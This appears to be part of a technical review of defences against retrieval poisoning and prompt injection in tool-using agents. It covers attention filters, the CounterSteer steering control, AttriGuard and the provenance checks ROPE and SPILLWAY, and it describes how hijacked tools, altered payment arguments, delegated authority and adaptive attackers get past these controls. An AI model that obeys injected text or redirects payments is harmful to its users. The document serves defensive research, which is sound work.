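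When a system retrieves several passages, comparing them can help detect a poisoned one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, reason that if one poisoned passage among ten determines the answer, it must have had an unusually large influence. They use attention as a rough measure of influence but do not claim that it shows what caused the answer. Their filter uses the model's attention weights to choose which passages to remove from the prompt.

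The filter first averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. If $A_{ij}$ is the average attention from answer token $i$ to context token $j$, passage $t$ gets the score

$$S_t = \sum_i \sum_{j \in \mathrm{Top}(t)} A_{ij}, \qquad n_t = 100 \times \frac{S_t}{\sum_u S_u}$$

$\mathrm{Top}(t)$ contains the passage's 5 or 10 most-attended tokens, or all of them. Counting a fixed number keeps long passages from scoring higher merely because they are long. The normalised score $n_t$ is the passage's percentage of the total.

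Ten equally influential passages would score 10 each, with a variance of zero. If one passage scores 30 and the rest share the remainder equally, the variance is about 44. Choudhary and colleagues set their threshold at 26.2, one standard deviation above the average variance in clean sets from one dataset. If the other nine passages score equally, one passage would cross the threshold at a score of about 25. When the variance exceeds the threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest score and computes the scores again. It stops when the variance falls below the threshold or when it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to have planted. In the main tests, that limit was one passage in ten.

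The table shows results on questions about recent news. One passage gave a false answer, and the filter counted all tokens. The scores for GPT-4o came from Mistral 7B because GPT-4o's attention weights are not public.

| Model | Accuracy without attack: no filter | Filter | Accuracy under attack: no filter | Filter | Attack success: no filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 64% | 50% | 57% | 23% | 9% |
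| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 17% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 67% | 21% | 57% | 29% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 56% | 57% | 46% | 53% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 63% | 56% | 61% | 27% | 9% |

The filter cut attack success by about half or more in every model, but it also lowered accuracy by up to 8 points when there was no attack. An older defence, which answers from each passage separately and keeps the words that recur, let through even fewer of these attacks (3% to 6%). However, it fails on questions whose answer combines facts from several passages.

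The filter can discard correct passages because it removes the most influential passage, whether or not it is false. If only one retrieved passage contains the right answer, the model should attend to it heavily, and the filter may then remove it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that most passages are sound and that at least two support the correct answer. In six tests on clean sets, the filter removed a passage in 9% to 36% of cases. An operator who also steers attention toward documents should set the filter's threshold again with steering on, since steering changes the attention weights that the filter uses.

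The study also tested attackers who knew about the filter and tuned each false passage to avoid drawing an unusual share of the model's attention. They succeeded in 10% to 35% of cases, with an average of 22%. They had full access to the model and the retrieved passages, and a single question could take five hours of computation. Each rate is based on only 20 questions, chosen mainly from those on which an earlier attack had worked, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The highest rate, 7 successes in 20, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 57%. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer attack that succeeded in 72% of cases against an attention-based filter of this kind, compared with at most 17% for older attacks.

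### Training the model to handle its documents

An operator who can retrain the model can also train it to summarise disputed documents faithfully. Zahraei and colleagues did this with Tulu 3 8B, an open model, by repeating the stage of its training in which it learns to prefer one of two answers. They used 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer summarised a disputed document faithfully and the other didn't. The share of disputed claims that the model reported faithfully rose from 74% to 87%, and the gap between agreeable and disputed claims fell from 22 points to 11. The researchers didn't measure whether the retraining weakened the model's safety or its other abilities.

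For question answering, this training has the same drawback as steering toward documents, because it always rewards following the source. If a model will be given a mix of sound and poisoned documents, it needs training examples of both. It should learn to adopt a well-supported correction, ignore a passage that doesn't answer the question, and report a disagreement between its sources. Sound and false documents in the examples should have similar wording and layout, or the model may learn to recognise the format, as the injection probes of Kale and Vishwanath did. Goyal and Daumé raise a related concern that steering tuned on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

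Some cases are beyond all of these methods. Choudhary and colleagues note that when one passage supports the right answer and another supports a false one, a filter can't determine which is correct without outside evidence. If the planted canteen page is the only one retrieved, and the model never learned the opening hours, neither steering nor retraining can supply them. The operator then has to rely on information outside the model, such as who edited the page and when. False data returned by an agent's tools poses the same problem.

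## Testing in agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the user's task, calls a tool such as an email client or a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. A hijacked agent can do more harm than a chatbot that gives a bad answer, because the agent may send money before anyone notices.

The loop also gives hostile text more chances to affect the model. Each tool result stays in the context, with its keys and values in the cache, so the model can ignore an instruction at step three and still attend to it at step thirty. The model may also copy part of the instruction into its own notes. A control that edits only tool results doesn't change the copy, because the serving software marks the notes as the model's own writing.

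### Long tasks

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 40 long command-line tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a service. The tests planted 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. A language model that read the records judged that the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, with a range of 3.2% to 41.9% across models. The average was 15.4% according to automatic checks of the final state. No model openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a test that identifies failed attacks only by open refusals would miss almost all of them.

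Models that took more steps on harmless tasks were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50. But within a single model, task length had about zero correlation with attack success, so the pattern may reflect differences between the models rather than longer exposure to hostile text.

On a subset of cases where attacks often worked, written safety instructions cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, although their effect on utility varied between models. Guard models trained on chat safety cut attack success only to about 44%. Tests of an internal control therefore need to compare it with written instructions as well as with no defence.

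### Building the CounterSteer vector

Russinovich published CounterSteer in September 2026 for use in agents. Most of the work in it is finding a vector that changes behaviour when subtracted from tool results.

Russinovich places an instruction in a tool result and varies four things: how much authority the instruction claims, its voice, the action it requests, and whether the context gives the model permission to follow it. For gpt-oss-20b, this produced 576 episodes from 24 samples. The model obeys the instruction in some episodes and resists it in others. To keep the sample's topic out of the vector, he groups episodes that share a sample and a permission setting and subtracts each group's average activation. The direction is then the difference between the two remaining averages, scaled to length 1:

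$$\hat d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{obeyed}} - \bar a_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{obeyed}} - \bar a_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

Varying the permission was essential, because without it the direction did not carry over to new cases.

He ranks candidate directions by how consistent they are across different parts of the data, and by how well they distinguish obeyed from resisted instructions at an authority level left out of the fit. These scores aren't conclusive. The direction for GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.31 to 0.33 for consistency, well below the guideline of 0.70, but it passed the later tests.

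In the deciding causal test, subtracting the direction must lower attack success on new attacked cases and adding it must raise attack success, while the agent keeps working. A damaged model may stop obeying injections simply because it no longer works, so a rise is stronger evidence than a fall. Adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 61.5% to 82.7% on GLM-4.5-Air. Random vectors of the same size never raised it. Gemma 4 31B couldn't show a rise because every attack in its test already succeeded without the control.

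During prefill, CounterSteer replaces the residual stream $h$ at each tool-result token with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat d \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along $\hat d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit turns the vector without stretching it. On gpt-oss-20b, $\alpha$ is about 8 and the edit acts at layers 12, 16 and 20. On Qwen3-30B, $\alpha$ is 12 and the layers are 8, 20 and 32. The edit never touches the system prompt, the user's message or the generated text, but everything the model writes later draws on the edited cache. It had no measurable effect on speed.

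### Results on five models

In AgentDojo's simulated applications, software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Russinovich ran each model on the same 180 of the benchmark's 629 pairs of task and attack.

| Model | Attack success: no control | CounterSteer | Compromises blocked | Introduced | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 70 | 0 | 94.4% |
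| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 75 | 0 | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 42 | 0 | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 11 | 2 | 100% |

Llama's results are the least informative because it completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without an attack. Gemma's loss of utility is four tasks out of 56, which could be chance.

AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder and more open-ended tasks, gave similar results for security. The attack success rate fell from 39.3% to 3.1% on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2% to 2.1% on Qwen3-30B. On GLM-4.5-Air it fell from 15.6% to 6.7%, but the model kept only 78.8% of its benign utility, a loss that had not appeared in the AgentDojo results.

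How much the vector harms performance also depends on what the agent does with its tool results. When Russinovich presented standard test questions to gpt-oss-20b as tool results, its score on grade-school maths stayed at 91.2%, but its score on multiple-choice questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and its score for following instructions fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The drop in following instructions is unsurprising, since the vector is meant to stop the model from treating tool results as instructions. The drop on multiple-choice questions matters more for an agent that has to compare several options on a web page.

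Much of the loss in benign utility seems to come from disturbing the activations at all. In an early run with a short output limit, CounterSteer lowered benign utility by 14.5 points, while two random vectors of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. In a separate tool-hijack test, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one. Russinovich tried too few random vectors for that difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the causal test is better evidence that the direction matters.

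### Attackers who rewrite their text

AutoDojo is an automated attacker that revises each injection after seeing how the protected agent responded. Against six rounds of revision, the CounterSteer control lowered the attacker's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Most of the remaining attack success on gpt-oss-20b came from the attacker's starting texts, which had a 14.7% success rate before any revision. Revising them added only 2.8 percentage points, but Russinovich didn't test more than six rounds, and other defences have failed against attackers with much larger budgets.

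He also tested several other defences in the same software, including AGRI's probe-triggered warnings and the retraining method SecAlign. *CachePrune* removes selected parts of the cached keys and values of untrusted text. PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and DeBERTa are filters that delete suspicious tool results. The first three columns of figures come from AgentDojo runs on gpt-oss-20b, separate from the runs above.

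| Defence | Attack success | User's task done under attack | Benign utility kept | AutoDojo success: gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 55% | 100% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 72% | 90.6% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | – | 78.0% | 14.3% | 41.1% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 69% | 88.7% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 31% | 100% | 52.7% | 67.0% |
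| PIGuard | 1.1% | 11% | 58.2% | 16.6% | 36.0% |
| DeBERTa | 3.4% | 17% | 47.2% | 14.6% | – |
| SecAlign | – | – | 90.4% | 16.0% | – |

PIGuard and DeBERTa stopped more AgentDojo attacks than CounterSteer, but they did so by deleting more than half of the harmless tool results. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless results, but under attack it removed poisoned messages that also contained information the agent needed, so the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence.

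AGRI is the closest alternative to CounterSteer. On gpt-oss-20b, it stopped more attacks than CounterSteer but reduced utility more. On Qwen3-30B, it preserved all of the model's benign utility and limited the success rate of ordinary attacks to 10.0%, but AutoDojo succeeded more than twice as often against it as against CounterSteer. In many of the failures, AGRI's probe detected the injection and inserted the warning, but the model carried out the attack anyway.

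In an older AgentDojo run with a shorter output limit, 9 of 180 attacks succeeded against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer, but the difference is too small to rank them. Some of SecAlign's lost utility came from refusing legitimate instructions in tool results.

The comparison has a weakness, since Russinovich ran it to evaluate his own method and rebuilt AGRI and CachePrune from their published descriptions. He first checked his version of CachePrune on a task like the one in its original study, where it cut attack success from 51% to 1%.

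He also replayed 2,018 texts that had beaten other defences in a public competition. They succeeded in 128 of 2,052 cases on the unprotected gpt-oss-20b and in none with CounterSteer. Only those 128 cases are informative, because the other attacks failed even without CounterSteer. In the exact-vector test described earlier, 2 of 52 attacks succeeded.

### Hijacked tools, altered arguments and delegated authority

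Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. In a *tool hijack*, hostile text makes the agent do something else, such as emailing the user's files to a stranger. In *parameter manipulation*, the agent makes the payment, but sends it to the attacker's account. In *delegated authority*, the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, and the attacker has edited the document.

Russinovich tested tool hijack and parameter manipulation separately, using about 50 new cases of each in which an agent read a web page.

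| Model | Tool hijack: no control | CounterSteer | Parameter manipulation: no control | CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 0% | 96% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | – | – | 81% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 4% | 100% | No workable strength |

CounterSteer largely stopped tool hijack in these tests, but it did much less in a test with several turns. Attacks on GLM-4.5-Air in that test succeeded 94.8% of the time without the control and 78.1% with it, even though the edit was active on the injected text. Good single-turn results therefore don't guarantee protection over several turns.

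CounterSteer did much worse against parameter manipulation once the attacker could try different wordings. It lowered the success rate per attempt from 71% to 30%, but the search over 24 wordings still succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The same search succeeded in all 18 cases with spotlighting and 17 with CachePrune, but in only one with SecAlign, and that one was arguably a scoring error. SecAlign's training had included the kinds of wording that the search used, so its advantage might shrink against unfamiliar wordings.

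CounterSteer does not cover delegated authority, which accounts for many of the attacks that still succeeded in AgentDojo. Nine of the benchmark's user tasks, which make up 36 of the 180 cases, tell the agent to follow instructions it will find in a document. On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer reduced successful attacks from 29 to 14 in these delegated cases and from 55 to none in the others. On Qwen3-30B, 5 of the 13 attacks that still succeeded did not involve delegation. Russinovich separated the delegated cases after looking at the failures, which is a reason for caution, though he did so based only on the wording of the user's request.

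The distinction is hardest to draw in banking tasks, where AutoDojo still succeeded 45.8% of the time against CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the successful attack adds a false item to the bill. Like the wiki page about the canteen, the item contains no instruction for the control to suppress.

### Reading a decision without controlling it

To find out why parameter manipulation survives, Russinovich trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes' AUROC was only 0.53 at the injected text and no higher at the end of the prompt. It rose to between 0.82 and 0.90 at the point where the model writes the altered argument.

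The attack seems to work through the model's reasoning, where the model first quotes the injected sentence and then adopts it. The model writes the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output. By then, it has repeated the hostile instruction in text that CounterSteer doesn't edit. Russinovich therefore concludes that the model makes the decision while reasoning, though linear probes could have missed an earlier decision.

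To address this, Russinovich steered where the decision is readable, subtracting the new direction at every generated token with the largest strength that left the agent able to act. In a test on 65 new cases, attacks succeeded in 4 with the extra steering and 5 without it. The search over wordings still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases, down from 13.

The same gap between reading a model's internal state and controlling its behavior appeared elsewhere. One direction cleanly separated successful attacks from failed ones, but steering along it left attack success at about 30%. He concludes that the direction recorded the outcome of the model's decision. Changing that record would not change a decision made elsewhere in the model.

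Steering along a direction may also change behaviour in one model but not in another. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along a direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often injections succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, steering along the corresponding direction at matched strength did not change the success rate, although steering along CounterSteer's own direction did. An operator who moves a control to a new model should therefore repeat the causal test, even if the detector works well there.

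It is also unclear whether text that the model copies from an injection can carry an attack past CounterSteer into later turns. In 18 test cases, the model often repeated the injected instruction in its first answer but never acted on it in the next turn, with or without the control. Within a single turn, CounterSteer reduced the cases in which the model quoted the instruction from 7 of 24 to none. This suggests that the control prevents some copying, but the attacks were too weak even without the control to settle the question.

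### Cutting attention to the injection

Another way to test what causes an agent's action is to block its attention to the suspected text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *IterInject*, using Qwen3.5-27B on 90 AgentDojo cases. The attack had succeeded in 28 of these cases, partly worked in 30 and failed in 32. They blocked attention to the injection in one group of layers at a time, or added a constant to the injection's attention scores, and counted how often the agent's tool-call behaviour flipped.

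| Change in attention to the injection | Layers | Cases | Behaviour flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 3–27 | 28 successful attacks | 4 (14%) |
| Blocked | 31–47 | 28 successful attacks | 9 (32%) |
| Blocked | 51–63 | 28 successful attacks | 3 (11%) |
| Scores lowered by 2 | 31–47 | 28 successful attacks | 2 (7%) |
| Scores lowered by 10 | 31–47 | 28 successful attacks | 10 (36%) |
| Scores raised by 2 | 31–47 | 32 failed attacks | 7 (22%) |
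| Scores raised by 10 | 31–47 | 32 failed attacks | 15 (47%) |

The middle-to-late layers mattered most, though the gap between 9 and 4 cases is small. Chen and colleagues propose a defence that lowers the scores of untrusted text in those layers, but their results suggest this wouldn't be enough. Lowering a score by 10 divides the attention weight by about 22,000 before rescaling, which is almost the same as blocking it, yet 18 of the 28 successful attacks did not flip. The injection could still affect the agent through other layers. An operator would also have to suppress whole tool results, because the injected tokens wouldn't be labelled. Finally, a flip in behaviour doesn't show that the agent completed the user's task.

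Raising the scores shows that boosting the wrong span can help an attack. An increase of 2, the same as in the earlier InstABoost example, made about a fifth of the failed attacks succeed, even though it acted in only some of the layers.

Chen and colleagues also swapped internal states between early and late versions of an attack, which changed the outcome in only 1 or 2 of 28 cases. They conclude that the later versions work by shifting the model's attention rather than by changing its representation of the text. These two explanations are hard to separate, because the model computes its attention from the same internal states.

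An operator without access to the model's internals can run a related test. Before each tool call, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent with the tool results rewritten to remove anything that might direct its behaviour. The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so that any change comes from the rewriting. If the agent no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard blocks the original one. In the electricity example, the agent still proposes the payment because the user requested it, but it should no longer propose emailing files to a stranger.

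AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on four models in two benchmarks, lowered utility on benign tasks by about 3%, and roughly doubled the agent's token use. An adaptive attacker who knew the defence succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well on fixed attacks. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets an untrusted document fully determine the action, because rewriting can't reveal a conflict with the user's wishes when the user has asked for whatever the document says.

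### Steered states that build up in the cache

A control can also become less reliable over many turns without an attack. Ordinary steering changes the activations of each token the model generates, and the cache stores the changed keys and values. On the next turn, the model reads them while the control steers it again. *Improving Activation Steering*, a summary of a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026, calls this *KV-cache contamination*.

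A simplified model shows how the effect could grow. Suppose that each turn adds a shift $s$ and carries over a share $r$ of the total shift from the previous turn. After $n$ turns the total is

$$s\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the original shift. If $r$ is 0.9, it reaches 6.5 times the original after ten turns. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how a strength that is safe in a one-turn test could be too high over many turns.

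Researchers have found this kind of decline when steering a model's persona or topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20 turns and counted the replies that were fluent and matched the target concept. With a standard steering vector, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. With another steering method, it fell from 52% to 37%, so the size of the decline depends on the method.

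The proposed repair is *Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering* (GCAD). It measures what a system prompt adds to the output of the attention layers, then adds a similar but smaller change there, with a gate that sets how much to apply at each token. On Qwen2.5-7B, coherence fell by an average of 1.9 points over a conversation with GCAD, compared with 18.6 points with ordinary steering. At the tenth turn, the intended persona trait scored 93.1% with GCAD and 78.0% with ordinary steering.

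In those tests, a written prompt stayed stable over the conversation, which supports the idea that the cached steering caused the decline. But in the 20-turn experiment on Qwen3-8B, the share of good replies with a system prompt alone fell from 91% to 71%. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't show how much of a given decline is due to the cache.

Neither experiment involved hostile text. If an operator used GCAD for safety, its gate would need the same tests as any other detector that reads the context. CounterSteer avoids one source of build-up because it doesn't steer generated tokens, but its edited tool results stay in the cache. To check whether the cache caused a decline, an operator could stop at a late turn, recompute the cache from the same text without steering, and compare the next answer with the one from the steered cache.

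### Checking where an argument came from

Internal controls try to stop the model from proposing a harmful action. Provenance checks instead trace where a proposed action's arguments came from. They can therefore stop a payment to the attacker's account even if the model has accepted the false account number.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the sensitive arguments of any tool call that changes something or sends data out. Each of these arguments must appear in a trusted source that the task allows. Trusted sources are the user's request, an authenticated source that the user named, and protected records of the user's own past actions. Before the task starts, a language model reads the request and other trusted information and sets a rule for each argument. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so wording in a tool result cannot create an exception.

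Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the amount in an email from Alice. An account number in her message can pass the check if the email system has verified her address, but the same number in a stranger's message fails, even if the stranger signs as Alice. The check relies on that verification, so it wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken over Alice's account.

On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, about a fifth fewer than the 46.7% it completed with no defence. With three other defences that restrict tool use, it completed 6.7% to 18.3%.

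A newer method, *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), doesn't need a separate set of rules for each task. It relies on the structured data that many tools return. An email tool, for example, puts the sender's address in one field and the message in another. SPILLWAY normally allows an action's destination if the user named it or a tool returned it in such a field. If the destination appears only in free text, SPILLWAY blocks it unless a fixed rule or a separate language model approves it. SPILLWAY removes likely injections before this step, so the model never evaluates destinations in the removed text.

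In tests of SPILLWAY on three models and four AgentDojo applications, the benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of SPILLWAY's rules removes text in that attack's format. An attack trained with reinforcement learning is a better test, and it succeeded in 0.6% of cases. Lim and colleagues also ran ROPE on seven sets of tasks and found that some attacks got through on three of them, while none got through SPILLWAY. SPILLWAY's main guarantee assumes that attackers write only free text, but an attacker who sends an email from their own address also controls the sender field.

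A trusted source can still supply the wrong value. The user's payment records may contain account numbers for both a landlord and a plumber, and a check that accepts anything from those records would let the agent send the rent to the plumber. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore requires that an argument come from an allowed source and that the user's request authorise that particular value. These requirements also catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

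Provenance checks address the two problems that CounterSteer doesn't solve, since they examine the altered argument itself and can limit what a user's delegation covers. They seem to complement CounterSteer well, but Russinovich didn't test the two together. Provenance checks need software that tracks the source of each value, and someone has to decide which arguments are sensitive.

Their protection mostly covers only the action's destination and other guarded arguments. An agent may still send an email to the right person with a false statement in the body, or tell its user something untrue. ROPE excludes misleading replies from its scope, so an agent that reads the planted wiki page could still tell an employee that the canteen closes at noon.
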